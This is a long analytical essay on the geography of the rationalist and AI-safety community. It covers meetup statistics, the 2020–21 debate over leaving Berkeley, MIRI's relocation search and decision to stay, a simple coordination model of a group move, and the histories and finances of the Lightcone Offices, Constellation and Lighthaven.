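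The decline after 2022 is harder to interpret. It overlaps with the return to the Bay Area, which could have taken organisers away from smaller places. An initial burst of enthusiasm for seeing people again may also have worn off. Either way, the list settled well above its 2019 level. The spring rounds, which Alexander runs as a second chance to advertise, grew much later, so lockdowns are unlikely to have caused that growth. Alexander (2023) counted just over 80 cities in *Spring Meetups Everywhere 2023*, and there were more than 180 by Astral Codex Ten's *Meetups Everywhere Spring 2025* (2025).

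A longer list of meetups does not necessarily mean more people attended. The 81 confirmed meetups in 2019 drew 1,476 people, an average of 18. The 43 events that sent in data in 2017 averaged nearly 17. About 50 of the 2019 meetups had ten people or fewer. No comparable worldwide total exists for the years after the pandemic, so it is unknown whether the typical group grew or shrank.

Some entries on the list are barely groups. Baghdad has been listed in several years, and its organiser described the job in a comment on Astral Codex Ten as Sisyphean, "hoping against hope that someone will attend". In 2026 the Leipzig meetup drew three regulars from a chat group of 23, and no newcomers. Skyler, who coordinates the rounds, counted 31 American states in the spring 2026 list, but estimated in a comment on Astral Codex Ten that only a little over twenty had meetups more than twice a year.

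The list also leaves out some groups. San Francisco had a lively monthly meetup but was missing in spring 2026 because nobody had submitted it. When events are within 30 to 60 minutes' travel of each other, Skyler often lists only one, so that people gather at one large meetup. Astral Codex Ten's *Meetups Everywhere Spring 2026* (2026) lists more than 180 cities. Given these omissions, that total is best read as the number of places where someone was willing to host.

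Even a well-attended meetup may have little lasting effect. In 2019 the advertised event in a city drew on average 2.3 times as many people as the group's usual meetings, and 6.1 times as many where Alexander came in person. Two established groups tracked their newcomers in 2017, and at most 17% came back for the next meeting. But Slate Star Codex's *Meetups Everywhere 2019* (2019) mentions that some groups from the 2018 round had survived or reported permanent increases in membership.

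Alexander concluded from his 2019 tour that the strongest communities had group houses. He found many other meetups pleasant but "kind of superficial", because people discussed a favourite post or their jobs and went home. In some cities, people were mourning the loss of the main house and listed things they could no longer do. Berkeley's meetup that autumn drew 105 people to a group house. The campus meetup in August 2021 was slightly larger, even though most of the old houses had closed.

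### Work and recruitment favour different places

In the autumn 2020 debate about leaving Berkeley, Vaniver argued that concentration helped people get work done, and that ideally every rationalist and effective altruist organisation would be in the same place. But he thought recruitment benefited from dispersion, because a healthy community near every major university and in every technology centre would reach many more people. He added that organisations could also help newcomers by doing more of their thinking in public, in writing that would last.

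Spreading people across cities leaves fewer potential collaborators in the same place but gives newcomers more places to find a group. Three hundred people in one city form 44,850 possible pairs of collaborators. If they are divided equally among ten cities, only 4,350 of those pairs live in the same place, but a curious student can now find a group of 30 in any of the ten. These figures exaggerate the advantage of a hub, because nobody works with 299 others. Still, dispersal makes it harder to find the one person who has the right skill and is free.

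Alexander's 2019 tour was a small example of how organisations could stay in one place while a few of their people went to meet readers in Boston, New York and elsewhere. Buck Shlegeris and a few other effective altruists from the Bay Area travelled with him, partly to meet people who might work for effective altruist organisations. The Sunday talks and their published transcripts served some of the same purpose without the travel. Tours need local groups to visit, and a successful hub tends to recruit the people who run those groups.

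Vaniver wondered whether the other communities would have been healthier without that drain. Seattle had lost members to Berkeley, but Alexander still ranked it with the Bay Area among the really great communities in 2019. Smaller communities have fewer members to spare. In 2026, a reader noticed that Ohio had gone from several meetups to none on the list. Someone who had run one there over a decade earlier replied that they had moved to the Bay, and added, "Probably many such cases." A new organiser in Columbus had sent in the form too late for the original list, and Skyler added the meetup afterwards.

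## Why did the community and MIRI not move elsewhere?

People had been telling Berkeley's rationalists to move almost since they first arrived. In *The rationalist community's location problem*, mingyuan listed the usual suggestions, which included New York, Prague, a castle, a private island and "wherever the speaker is from". She had always dismissed them because she couldn't imagine hundreds of people giving up their jobs, leases and friends at the same time. But by September 2020 the pandemic had scattered many of them. She thought this was the community's best chance to choose a new centre deliberately, and she invited readers to argue for a city.

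She also listed the requirements for a new home. Most of the Berkeley group were American citizens, the rest had gone to great trouble to get American visas, and MIRI and CFAR were American nonprofits, so leaving the country would be difficult. The town had to suit people who spoke only English and preferred not to own a car. It also had to allow group houses, but many American municipalities forbid unrelated adults from sharing a home.

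### Everyone had a different city in mind

Scott Alexander suggested Austin, Phoenix, Salt Lake City or Colorado Springs, where housing cost less than half as much as in the Bay Area. Other commenters argued for Berlin, Boston, Ann Arbor, Madison, Manchester and Oulu, a Finnish city near the Arctic Circle. One wanted to start a new town in a Wyoming county of about 2,000 people and offered $100,000 towards it if enough others were interested. Several recommended the place where they already lived, as mingyuan had predicted. The commenter from Madison began by saying there was little value in adding another pitch because so many had achieved nothing.

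The objections show how much people's needs differed. Berlin was cheap, and newcomers could get by in English. But one commenter thought most software engineers would take a pay cut of about 70% by moving there, and another pointed out that Germany bans homeschooling, which many members planned for their children. An independent researcher cared much more about rent than salary. This person had just moved from the Bay Area to Las Vegas, into an apartment 50% larger for roughly half the rent, and no longer had to worry about money in the coming year. The researcher might have chosen Phoenix or Salt Lake City instead if either had had a group of rationalists.

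Some commenters wanted more than one hub. One proposed adding a second hub and leaving Berkeley as it was, which would require enough people but no consensus. Vaniver replied that New York had long been a second hub, and he doubted that the community had ever had the numbers or the commitment to sustain two. Another commenter thought a single hub was fragile because a bad idea or a hostile campaign could reach everyone at once. This commenter wanted several linked cities whose members would spend six months or a year in each other's communities.

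Vaniver considered a joint move "basically impossible" because people needed incompatible things. He had more hope for moves that would make sense even if nobody else came. For example, someone could buy a house in a small town within commuting distance of Berkeley, and friends could buy nearby houses as they came up for sale.

Alexander made the most concrete proposal for moving everyone. He pointed to the Free State Project, which had asked 20,000 libertarians to promise to move to the same American state. He suggested that the rationalists start by consulting MIRI, CFAR and the Centre for Effective Altruism. If those organisations were willing, or if people decided to go without them, the community would vote on a destination and open a pledge. Nobody would have to move until enough others had signed, which Alexander guessed might mean about 50 people. He said he was probably too tied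 to his own group house to take part.

Rob Bensinger, who led MIRI's communications, replied that MIRI was very seriously considering leaving the Bay Area, most likely for Canada or another part of the United States, but that it might also stay. He advised people not to plan their lives around a confident prediction that it would stay. Others were waiting for MIRI's decision, and a member of the LessWrong team wrote in the same discussion that the team would much rather move with MIRI and CFAR than away from them.

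### The case for staying

By the start of November, mingyuan had turned the replies into a public spreadsheet with nearly 1,500 cells. She worked at MIRI but was writing on her own behalf, and she concluded that people could not settle the question with any spreadsheet until they agreed on what mattered most. Her priorities were keeping the in-person community together and making sure its members felt safe.

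Oliver Habryka suspected that the rationalist community would barely exist without its Berkeley hub. She wasn't sure he was right, but if there was a serious chance that he was, moving somewhere few people could follow was a large gamble. MIRI's favourites that autumn were the Toronto area and rural New Hampshire, within a couple of hours' drive of Boston. She and her housemates went through all the rationalists they knew and could think of only five who might follow MIRI to New Hampshire.

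This was a rough test, because they were guessing what their friends would do, and some might have chosen differently once MIRI had actually left. But she estimated that at least 400 rationalists had lived in the Bay Area before the pandemic, and five people are little more than 1% of that. Even if she had missed nine out of every ten people who would have followed MIRI, the total would have been only 50.

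Members disagreed more about safety. Some wanted to leave because they feared political violence in the United States, which mingyuan found hard to understand. She thought such violence remained very unlikely, that anyone with a car and a passport could leave later if things got worse, and that the countryside, where many people owned guns, was not obviously safer than a city. Vaniver was more worried about a slow decline, in which the Bay Area might become a little more hostile each month after the community had wasted its best chance to leave together. Another commenter argued that personal safety was the wrong measure, because the community could fail at its main purpose without anyone being in danger if the local culture made people afraid to say true but unpopular things.

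She recommended that both MIRI and the community stay in the Bay Area, where researchers who wanted quiet could live in the suburbs or in North Berkeley. If California became unworkable, she thought everyone should move to the Boston area, and if the whole country became unworkable, to Oxford. She recommended staying even though she thought she disliked living in the Bay more than most members did. If she could have moved the whole community at will, she would probably have chosen Oxford.

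One reader who agreed expected a move to set the community back about five years, even if the community survived. Another would have happily moved to Boston with the community but still thought the Bay was the obvious default.

### MIRI's search for a place to think

According to *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), MIRI moved most of its operations to more rural areas in March 2020, and many of its researchers spent the year living and working together in small quarantine groups. They found "surprisingly large benefits" in living somewhere quiet with colleagues. Research and coordination felt faster, and they were quicker to test ideas and drop the bad ones. Staff had noticed before that small retreats produced unusually good conversations, and they now hoped to build a workplace where every day was like that.

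These are the researchers' own impressions, from a year in which MIRI made limited progress on the research it had cared about most. Its leaders had largely given up on a programme they began in 2017, and they considered that change of direction the biggest result of the faster feedback. The feedback may well have led to the change, but the programme had already disappointed them in 2019, so they might have dropped it in Berkeley too. The experience is also weak evidence for remote work, because these researchers had lived with their colleagues, away from the city and the larger community around it.

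MIRI had been considering a move for several years, partly because of the Bay Area's housing crisis and what it called other "governance failures". Many of its staff had left Berkeley by then, which made moving easier. On 8 May 2021 Bensinger announced on LessWrong that MIRI would move "with high probability" and might choose a place within six weeks.

MIRI's main requirement was a place where researchers could think unusually well. It wanted a small campus, or land to build one on, that was quiet and close to nature but within driving distance of a city, with at least 20 acres and preferably 50. For about 18 researchers and 10 other staff, Bensinger considered anything under 5,000 square feet of buildings too small and 20,000 ideal. The Berkeley office had about 10,600. He also asked about the local culture, including whether neighbours would put social pressure on staff by treating an attempt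 to save the world as silly.

Very few properties met these conditions. MIRI had heard good things about Madison, for example, but found nothing suitable for sale there. Hundreds of hours of searching turned up 30 promising parts of the United States and five favourites. The staff liked Austin, Reno and southern New Hampshire, but none of the three had a suitable campus. The other two favourites were Bellingham and Peekskill.

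| | Bellingham, Washington | Peekskill, New York |
|---|---|---|
| Population | about 90,000 | about 24,000 |
| Nearest big American city | Seattle, 80–120 minutes by car | New York, 65–75 minutes by train |
| What MIRI liked | a livelier town, closer to friends in the Bay Area | New York itself, and sites that needed less building |
| What worried MIRI | dark, cloudy winters | ticks carrying Lyme disease |

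Homes in Bellingham cost about 40% as much per square foot as in Berkeley, but both towns MIRI was considering had worse job markets than the Bay Area. Several of the most serious objections were about jobs. An Open Philanthropy employee, writing in a personal capacity, feared that both towns were too far from a major city for MIRI to hire good people. Open Philanthropy had provided more than two thirds of the support MIRI reported for 2020, so MIRI had reason to listen even to an unofficial opinion. The employee also thought candidates with working partners would be the most reluctant to move, because a couple can find two good jobs much more easily in a large city.

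People who had lived a similar distance from New York warned that an hour's train ride to Grand Central meant a trip of at least an hour and a half to anywhere they wanted to go, and sometimes more than two hours. Others liked the idea of working on the train. Bensinger imagined staff spending weekends in the city, and a colleague estimated that a Manhattan hotel room every Saturday night would cost about $1,000 a month.

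Bellingham's winters worried people more than MIRI had expected. One person who planned to move with the institute had severe seasonal depression and estimated a 40% or so chance of giving up on living near Seattle after a year or two. This person had kept fairly quiet to avoid complicating the decision, and a planning group can easily miss concerns that people hold back for this reason.

Every alternative had opponents too. Texas was passing new restrictions on abortion, and at least two commenters said a ban would rule the state out for them. Libertarians and other enthusiasts lobbied for New Hampshire, and one listed the Free State Project among its attractions. Another commenter worried more generally that a research institute in the woods suited one particular plan and would leave MIRI less flexible if its situation turned out differently.

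MIRI stayed for a similar reason. On 28 June, Blake Borgeson, the board member who had led the search, wrote that MIRI had decided not to leave the Bay Area unless a new reason arose. The change of research strategy had made its leaders less certain what the institute would look like in two or five years, and they did not want to take on the large cost of a move based on a guess. For the next year they would put less emphasis on working from Berkeley, and they expected some staff to live elsewhere. The two towns had also become less attractive. Bellingham seemed too isolated and too dark in winter, and the area around Peekskill had some of the highest rates of Lyme disease in the country.

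Borgeson mentioned neither partners' jobs nor the wider community. He said he had read all the feedback he could find, so the objections may have influenced him, and the commenter from Open Philanthropy was worried partly by Bellingham's isolation. But his explanation is plausible without those objections. An institution that has just abandoned its main research programme has good reason to avoid a commitment as hard to undo as a campus. Letting a few people work elsewhere cost much less and was easy to reverse.

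### Why nobody wanted to go first

MIRI's board could decide whether the whole institute moved. The community had nobody who could decide for it, so each member had to guess what the others would do. This could keep people in a city they disliked.

Suppose that living in the same place as everyone else is worth 30 points to each person, and that living near only some of them is worth a proportional share of the 30. A new city is also nicer than Berkeley, by 10 points. If a share *p* of the others move there, then:

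$$\text{value of staying} = 30(1-p) \qquad\qquad \text{value of moving} = 30p + 10$$

Moving is the better choice when

$$30p + 10 > 30(1-p), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

| Share of the others who move | Value of staying | Value of moving |
|---|---|---|
| none | 30 | 10 |
| 13% | 26 | 14 |
| one third | 20 | 20 |
| one half | 15 | 25 |
| all | 0 | 40 |

Everyone would be better off if they all moved, with 40 points each instead of 30. But someone who expects fewer than a third of the others to go should stay, and if everybody expects that, nobody moves. mingyuan was in roughly this position when she recommended the Bay despite preferring Oxford. For a community of 400, a third is about 133 people, and she had been able to name five.

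If packing up, finding a job and breaking a lease take 5 points off the value of moving, the required share rises from 33% to about 42%.

The example also shows why the pandemic looked like a good opportunity to move. If only a quarter of the community was still in Berkeley at the end of 2020 and the rest were scattered, Berkeley was worth 7.5 points (a quarter of 30). For the first time, that was less than the value of a new city with no rationalists (10 points).

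Berkeley lost the advantage of having the community nearby only while people were scattered. They were choosing where to live for years to come, so they cared where they expected their friends to end up. Many of those still in Berkeley were there because they hoped the others would come back. People could return without a group decision, but moving the community elsewhere would have required agreeing on one place over all the alternatives.

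The delay also made people more likely to stay in Berkeley. MIRI took nine months from the start of the public debate to decide, and meanwhile other people had leases to sign. One of them wrote under Bensinger's announcement that it was becoming "decision o'clock" and that they needed to know MIRI's choice that week if it was going to matter. By the time Borgeson answered, vaccines had made it easier to see friends in Berkeley again.

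### Would a pledge have solved the problem?

A pledge removes the danger of going first, because nobody has to leave until enough others have promised to. But what counts as enough? In the example, once more than a third have moved, the rest gain by following them, and in time everyone should arrive. If the rest don't follow, the people who signed end up worse off than they were before the pledge. To do better than the original 30 points without relying on anyone else, they need two thirds of the community to come with them:

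$$30p + 10 > 30, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

Two thirds of 400 is about 267 people. Alexander's tentative figure of 50 people is about 13% of the 400, which would have left each mover with 14 points.

The formula probably undervalues small groups, because it gives the fiftieth friend no more value than the three hundredth. One commenter thought a community of about 20 was much stronger than one of 100 and would have been happiest with a small group on a single street. For someone like that, 50 signatures would have been plenty. But a move of that size would have created one more small community and left the hub in Berkeley.

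Disagreement about where to go was a bigger obstacle. If everyone in the example left Berkeley but split evenly between two cities, each person would have 15 points from company and 10 from the nicer city, for a total of 25, which is less than they started with. With three cities, the total would be 20. The 10-point bonus also varied from person to person. An engineer who would lose most of their salary by moving to Berlin might have rated the city itself 10 points worse than Berkeley, and would have been worse off there even if everyone else came. A pledge can reassure people who want to go to the same place, but it gives people who don't want to go there no reason to sign.

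Alexander's plan put the vote before the pledge, so people who disliked the winning city could choose not to sign. The Free State Project, a libertarian group, had collected pledges first. In September 2001 it began gathering signatures from people willing to move to a small state that it had not yet chosen. When it had 5,000, in the summer of 2003, it let the signers rank ten states and used a Condorcet method, which picks the option that would beat each of the others in a head-to-head vote. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Libertarian group targets New Hampshire* (2003) reports that New Hampshire won, followed by Wyoming and Montana.

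People who sign before the place is chosen find it harder to back out over the choice, but they may still dislike it. Some members had opted out of New Hampshire, and a few of them helped start a rival project, the Free West Alliance, for people who preferred Idaho, Montana or Wyoming.

According to Reason's *The Free State Project Gets Halfway There*, members of the Free State Project pledged to move to New Hampshire within five years of the 20,000th signature and to be activists for liberty there. The organisers hoped to reach 20,000 signatures by 2006 but were only halfway by early 2010, when about 800 members lived in the state. The project announced the 20,000th signature on 3 February 2016, more than 14 years after it started collecting them.

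Alexander overstates the result when he says that the libertarians reached 20,000 signatures and moved. The five years ended in February 2021. In March 2026 the Concord Monitor reported the project's estimate that between 6,000 and 10,000 people had moved in 25 years. That is 30% to 50% of the number who had signed by 2016, and the true rate may be lower, since some of the movers may have signed later or never signed. The migration is still impressive, but the shortfall suggests that many people treat such a pledge as a statement of hope.

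If the rationalists had kept their promises at the same rate as the libertarians, they would have needed about 267 signatures to move 133 people, a third of the community, even at the most favourable estimate of 50%. To move two thirds, they would have needed more signatures than the community had members. A few hundred people who know each other would probably be more reliable than 20,000 strangers, because breaking the promise would mean letting down their friends. But the rationalists' task was harder, because libertarians could settle anywhere in New Hampshire and still vote there, while mingyuan wanted people to live within walking distance of each other. They also had months to organise, while the libertarians had taken years.

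A pledge might have worked if one destination had already been well ahead. Boston was the strongest candidate, since it had universities and technology jobs, and mingyuan had made it her second choice. If MIRI had chosen southern New Hampshire in the autumn of 2020, people considering a pledge for Boston would have had an employer nearby and a reason to decide quickly. But commenters could not agree on a second choice either. One of them, Viliam, pointed out that agreeing on one would have been useful even without a joint move. If nine people are going to leave the Bay Area anyway, they are better off all going to Boston than splitting up among Boston, Toronto and New Hampshire.

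### How good was Vaniver's forecast?

In November 2020, Vaniver put the chance that MIRI would stay in the Bay Area at more than 50%. He also expected more than three quarters of the area's in-person community to stay or return.

Vaniver was right about MIRI, though his forecast was not the obvious one at the time. MIRI's staff were happy in the countryside and its leaders were looking at property. As late as May 2021, Bensinger gave a 50% chance to a campus near Bellingham, Peekskill or somewhere similar and 50% to offices in a city such as Reno, leaving no chance of staying in Berkeley. Seven weeks later, MIRI decided to stay. One correct forecast at slightly better than even odds is only weak evidence of Vaniver's good judgement, but he had worked at MIRI and knew how many other organisations would be staying. He wrote that OpenAI was not going to move to Boston and that Open Philanthropy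 probably wasn't either.

Vaniver's forecast about the members is harder to check, because nobody counted who came back. mingyuan later estimated that fewer than 75 of about 300 Berkeley rationalists stayed through the lockdowns. For more than three quarters to have stayed or returned, over 150 of the roughly 225 who left would have had to come back, or about two in three. Her estimate of how many left may be too high, and people who only moved to Oakland or San Francisco would count in Vaniver's favour, since his forecast covered the whole Bay Area. Even so, two in three is a lot for a community whose central figures were almost entirely new by 2023, as she described it. Vaniver thought in November 2020 that the in-person community had mostly survived the quarantines, but by her account it was already dead by then.

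## What did Berkeley's shared offices and campus achieve after reopening?

In August 2021, soon after MIRI decided to stay in the Bay Area, Lightcone Infrastructure, which had grown out of the LessWrong team, opened a shared office in Berkeley. The Lightcone Offices offered free desks to people working on AI safety, effective altruism and rationalist projects until they closed on 24 March 2023. They are the closest thing the community has to a test of putting people in one building, though a very informal one. Nobody compared the tenants' work with their earlier work or with that of similar people elsewhere, so most of the evidence is the impressions of people who ran or used the offices.

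Ben Pace and Oliver Habryka, who ran the offices, explained the closure in *Shutting down the Lightcone Offices* (2023). Pace estimated that 500 to 600 people had used the offices. About 300 had keycards, and the remaining 200 to 300 were guests, partygoers and others missing from the 2022 keycard records. Roughly 100 people had more or less permanent access.

| Cost | Per month | Per year |
|---|---|---|
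| Rent | $70,000 | $840,000 |
| Food and drink | $35,000 | $420,000 |
| Contractors | $5,000 | $60,000 |
| Total | $110,000 | $1,320,000 |

Lightcone's staff time added about $75,000 a year. For 100 regular users, the total in the table comes to $13,200 each, slightly more than one LessWrong commenter's figure for a year's living costs in a group house. Pace thought the rent was about one and a half times what it needed to be. A normal lease would have saved about $280,000 a year, but Lightcone had started in a WeWork because it could open there in three weeks, and it stayed while it looked for somewhere permanent. Lightcone also rented a second floor for five or six months, which contributed to its total spending of nearly $3 million on the offices.

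One critic argued that this money would have paid for more research in Europe. The critic assumed that the offices held 30 full-time workers who would each have been a third less productive elsewhere, so the offices added ten months of work every month. For the same money, the critic claimed, 50 people in Europe could have had a salary, lodging and a desk, and none of them would otherwise have been doing the work. But the critic had mistaken $75,000 a year of staff time for a monthly cost, which raised the bill to $185,000 a month. The correct figure, about $116,000, would have supported 31 people at the critic's prices. To match them, the offices would have needed about 94 full-time workers. That is close to the number with permanent access, but many of those people probably didn't come in every day. The one-third figure was also a guess, and the comparison depends on it. Even if the offices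 doubled people's output, though, 31 full-time workers would add only about 16 months of work a month, so the offices would match the European option only if the critic had also underestimated the headcount.

### Faster learning, but few new projects

Faster learning was the most striking benefit that a tenant described. One commenter under *Shutting down the Lightcone Offices* felt that talking to so many alignment researchers had made them learn the field more than three times as fast. However, nobody else in their previous environment had worked on alignment, and they had used the offices most during a summer training programme, which also helped them. Their experience is good evidence that beginners gain from leaving isolation, but much weaker evidence that experienced researchers who already have colleagues to call would gain as well.

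Three organisations, FAR, AI Impacts and Encultured, had their main office there. Before the closure, Pace interviewed their leaders and 13 other users for about 45 minutes each and learned of benefits he hadn't known about. According to one commenter, the organisations raised the money for a new office within a few weeks. They evidently wanted to keep working near each other, although they were spending money from the same donors who had funded Lightcone, not their own.

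Pace was more disappointed by what tenants did together. He thought few new projects had come from collaborations in the offices, except between people who already had a long history together. He named some exceptions, including a series of mathematics talks and the teams working on shard theory, an account of how training shapes an AI system's values. But he felt that most people hadn't invested much in one another. He suspected this was partly because the offices left out the rest of people's lives, such as their social lives.

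That explanation fits the relaunch of LessWrong, which depended on Habryka and Vaniver knowing each other socially. Tenants of the Lightcone Offices could go home after work, without the years of shared dinners that let people in group houses find out whom they trusted.

Nineteen months may also have been too short for new organisations to form. Two people who met there in 2022 would not have known each other long when the offices closed, and a company they founded in 2024 would not appear in Pace's assessment. He had no estimate of how many projects a similar group would have started without a shared office. His observation makes it hard to believe that putting strangers in a building quickly produces new organisations, but it doesn't rule out a slower effect.

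### Did Berkeley make it harder to think?

Habryka had a more serious worry about living and working so close together. In October 2022 he wrote that many alignment researchers found it hard to think clearly in the community's social environment, and that many said they thought better after leaving Berkeley or getting some distance from its core. He didn't know whether their work had improved. People who felt worse after leaving may have been less likely to tell him, or may have come back.

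When a reader asked under the post what could cause this, one commenter blamed a status hierarchy with high stakes and unclear rules. The commenter felt a strong need to adopt certain views and display "good judgement" in order to work in the area. FTX's collapse made this worse by leaving less money and giving people more to lose by seeming unreasonable.

The same closeness that made it easy to change jobs in Berkeley also made it risky for researchers to look foolish. Where colleagues, housemates, friends and funders all know each other, news of one embarrassing failure can reach everyone who might offer the next grant or job. A researcher with an odd idea that will probably fail therefore has good reason to work on something respectable instead.

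Habryka feared that he had contributed to this. He wrote that he had given in to strong pressure to keep interesting but slightly awkward people out of the offices, and that doing so was probably a terrible mistake. A few years earlier, Sarah Constantin had called tolerance of such people the Berkeley community's core value. Another tenant thought that conversations had too often drifted from research to strategy and building the field.

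MIRI's researchers had also reported thinking better outside Berkeley in 2020, but they were living with their colleagues at the time. Their experience is consistent with Habryka's reports if a few close collaborators help people think and a large audience hinders them. In that case, moving to a quiet house with three colleagues could solve the problem, while working alone in another city might be a worse solution. The evidence is only what people said about their own thinking, and nobody seems to have checked it against their later writing.

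### Why Lightcone closed the offices

These complaints mattered less to the closure than Habryka's growing doubts about the communities the offices served. He had valued the offices because he believed the effective altruism, rationality and AI safety communities were roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems. He had been losing confidence in that for some time, and he lost much of what remained when FTX collapsed. He believed these communities had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the world might be better off without all three. He now thought the chance that growing the movement was harmful was too high to justify the effort.

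Habryka's reason for closing the offices concerned what the tenants were helping to build, and it would apply even if the offices had worked perfectly. If a movement is doing damage, helping its members work faster makes the damage worse. Readers who trust the movement more than he did can therefore reject his reason without changing their view of shared offices.

Pace shared his doubts but also had practical objections. Lightcone had by then acquired a run-down hotel, the Rose Garden Inn, and Pace thought he needed to spend at least a fifth of his week at any site to understand how it was doing. Offices were also hard to experiment with, because tenants expected to be given a desk and then left alone. Many people from the training programme had stayed for two and a half months, and he would rather have met them first at a four-day workshop and then invested in the most promising few. He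 wanted something like a continuous festival of workshops and retreats, perhaps with a small office attached. He later said the team had never concluded that in-person infrastructure was unimportant.

### Constellation and FAR.Labs

Other organisations kept the shared-office model going. The largest is Constellation, a nonprofit research centre in Berkeley that was already operating in 2022. Constellation's job notice *Program Coordinator (UX)* reports that more than 200 people from dozens of organisations use the centre each week, about twice the number who had regular access to the Lightcone Offices. Hundreds of others make shorter visits each year.

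Constellation also does more to manage the people who come. It offers a funded fellowship of three to six months for researchers who already work on AI safety full-time, as well as short visits, longer-term desks and an incubator for new organisations, and it houses training programmes. Its staff page lists 33 people, or about one for every six weekly users, including an executive chef. Many of them run programmes and events, the sort of work Pace felt an office left little room for.

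Constellation's users describe benefits much like those of the Lightcone Offices. Jaime Sevilla, who directs the research group Epoch AI, praised the lunch conversations about AI's future, and Aryan Bhatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, said that Constellation had the highest density of AI safety talent anywhere. Constellation chose these testimonials for its own website, so they may not be typical. According to the job notice, dozens of participants in its programmes went on to safety roles at frontier labs, METR and government institutes. But Constellation selects people who are likely to get such jobs anyway, and it has published no comparison with applicants it turned down.

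FAR.AI, the research nonprofit that had been one of the three organisations based at the Lightcone Offices, runs FAR.Labs, a smaller co-working space in Berkeley. FAR.Labs has 40 members, according to a 2025 job notice, *Senior Programs and Strategy Manager*. FAR.AI itself has more than 30 staff and doesn't insist that they all use the space. It was willing to fill the advertised post remotely if the person's hours overlapped enough with California's. It preferred Berkeley for anyone working in person, and offered catered lunch and dinner there.

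Such offices rarely pay for themselves. *Lighthaven DC* (2026), a feasibility study for a similar campus in Washington, attributes this largely to turnover. People leave a co-working space when a larger organisation hires them, when their project fails, or when it succeeds and needs more space. A manager who fills the empty desks with whoever can pay risks losing the culture that attracted the first tenants. Its author believed that Constellation, like similar spaces in San Francisco, New York and Washington, relied on grants or donors for its running costs.

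### Lighthaven

Lightcone turned the Rose Garden Inn into Lighthaven, a campus of about 30,000 square feet in downtown Berkeley. Most people come only for events. About 10 to 20 people, including Lightcone's team, have worked there permanently, compared with about 100 at the old offices. According to *Lighthaven DC*, the campus can comfortably hold a conference of about 500, and its largest room seats about 300. Mild weather lets organisers use the gardens for most of the year.

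The other big change was that Lightcone began charging most users. A former tenant of the offices had recommended this for any similar space, even if grants covered most of the price. Free desks attract more people than can fit, so somebody has to turn people away, and admission becomes a judgement of each applicant's worth. Charging does some of that sorting less personally. Lightcone still chooses whom to support by giving discounts or free use to events it considers valuable.

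Lightcone Infrastructure's December 2025 appeal, *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, called that year Lighthaven's busiest yet and reported more than 35 programmes and large events in a year, with many thousands of attendees. Lighthaven earned about $3.2 million in 2025 and spent about $3.6 million, including $1 million in mortgage interest. Donations covered the remaining $400,000, which is less than a third of what the old offices cost each year.

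The campus costs somewhat more than this suggests, because it depends on a $20 million loan from the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn at 5% interest, and the annual payments don't reduce the debt. *Lighthaven DC* reports that Lighthaven expected revenue of $3.5 million in 2026 and suggests this would cover the interest, although autumn bookings were sparse. If costs stayed at their 2025 level, Lighthaven would still fall $100,000 short, which is close to breaking even for a venue that doesn't always rent to the highest bidder.

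Lightcone Infrastructure's other work was a bigger financial risk to the campus than the events were. LessWrong and the remaining projects used about $1.7 million of donations in 2025 and earned little. Lightcone expected to shut down and start selling Lighthaven if it raised less than $1.4 million for the following year. Its donation page lists $1,457,155, about $57,000 above that minimum, though some donors may have given in other ways.

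### Short visits instead of permanent residence

Lighthaven lets people get some of the benefits of a hub without living in one. They keep their homes and jobs elsewhere, travel to Berkeley for a few days or weeks, and spend most of their waking hours with others who have also set the time aside. Meals and often beds are on the campus, so they can talk until late without commuting or cooking. More than 600 people came to LessOnline, Lightcone's conference for bloggers and their readers, in 2025. Mingyuan estimated that about 380 rationalists lived in the whole Bay Area before the pandemic.

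Longer residencies give people time to produce something. In November 2025, 41 writers paid to stay at Lighthaven for Inkhaven, a programme that required each of them to publish a post every day. They wrote about 212 of the 748 posts on LessWrong that month, and 11 of the 20 posts with the highest reader scores. About 5.2% of Inkhaven posts reached the top 20, compared with 1.7% of other posts. Inkhaven posts scored 50 points on average, and other posts scored 27.8.

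These results are unusually concrete for time spent together, but they don't isolate the effect of the building. The writers had chosen a demanding programme and paid for it, many could already write well, and residents could vote for each other's posts. The daily deadline might have worked nearly as well remotely. To find out, Lightcone would have to give the same deadline to similar writers who stayed at home.

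A weekend visit is long enough to meet somebody, hear an unfinished idea and decide whether to work together, but too short for most of the work itself. Constellation's fellowships last three to six months, which is closer to ordinary working life and lets researchers find out how they get on with colleagues after the initial excitement has passed.

### Is a good conference a reason to move?

Some visitors enjoy these events so much that they decide to live in Berkeley. Screwtape, a Boston-based organiser who often works on Lighthaven events, argued in *Do you love Berkeley, or do you just love Lighthaven conferences?* (December 2025) that they can mistake the conference for the city. The post describes a man, a composite of several real people, who goes to LessOnline, talks to strangers late into the night, and moves to Berkeley expecting more of the same. Half of his new friends turn out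 to live in places like Austin, Seattle and New York, and others live in San Jose or San Francisco, too far away to drop in on. He also has to work, pay a high rent and cook his own dinner, and his friends may be busy when he is free.

Screwtape thought the people made these events special, more than the venue or the city, and recommended asking where those people lived. Screwtape had fallen in love with the community at a gathering in New York, noticed that most of the people there worth seeing again came from Boston, and moved there. The move came in November 2019, which was terrible timing for a social life, but Screwtape still considered it an excellent decision. Screwtape accepted that Berkeley had more rationalists than anywhere else, and argued only that its lead over other cities was smaller than visitors imagined. A commenter from Boston had just tried to schedule a board game night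 and found that almost every evening that week already had something scheduled.

Another commenter, who had been heavily involved in both the New York and Berkeley communities, disagreed about how much Berkeley added. They said moving to Berkeley had been an "incredibly good decision" for their social life, and they were thriving there as they hadn't in any other city. They got much more of what had drawn them to their first rationalist events. They had an almost unlimited appetite for seeing friends and could spend nearly all their free time that way. They thought many other places would do for someone content with a weekly meetup and a couple of festivals a year.

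The reply is a counterexample to the idea that the magic disappears once the conference ends, but its writer called the outcome lucky and had heard of people who came without a job in the community's professional network and took years to find good company. Another resident, replying to Screwtape, warned that Berkeley was unusually professionalised and that its many competing social events could make it harder to find a community. A newcomer with a desk at Constellation would meet the same people at lunch every day, while one with an ordinary programming job would have to find them after work.

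Someone deciding whether to move would therefore learn more from an ordinary month in Berkeley than from another festival. Some writers have taken temporary positions at Lighthaven as a first step towards moving to the Bay Area full-time.

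## How did AI companies draw safety work back toward San Francisco?

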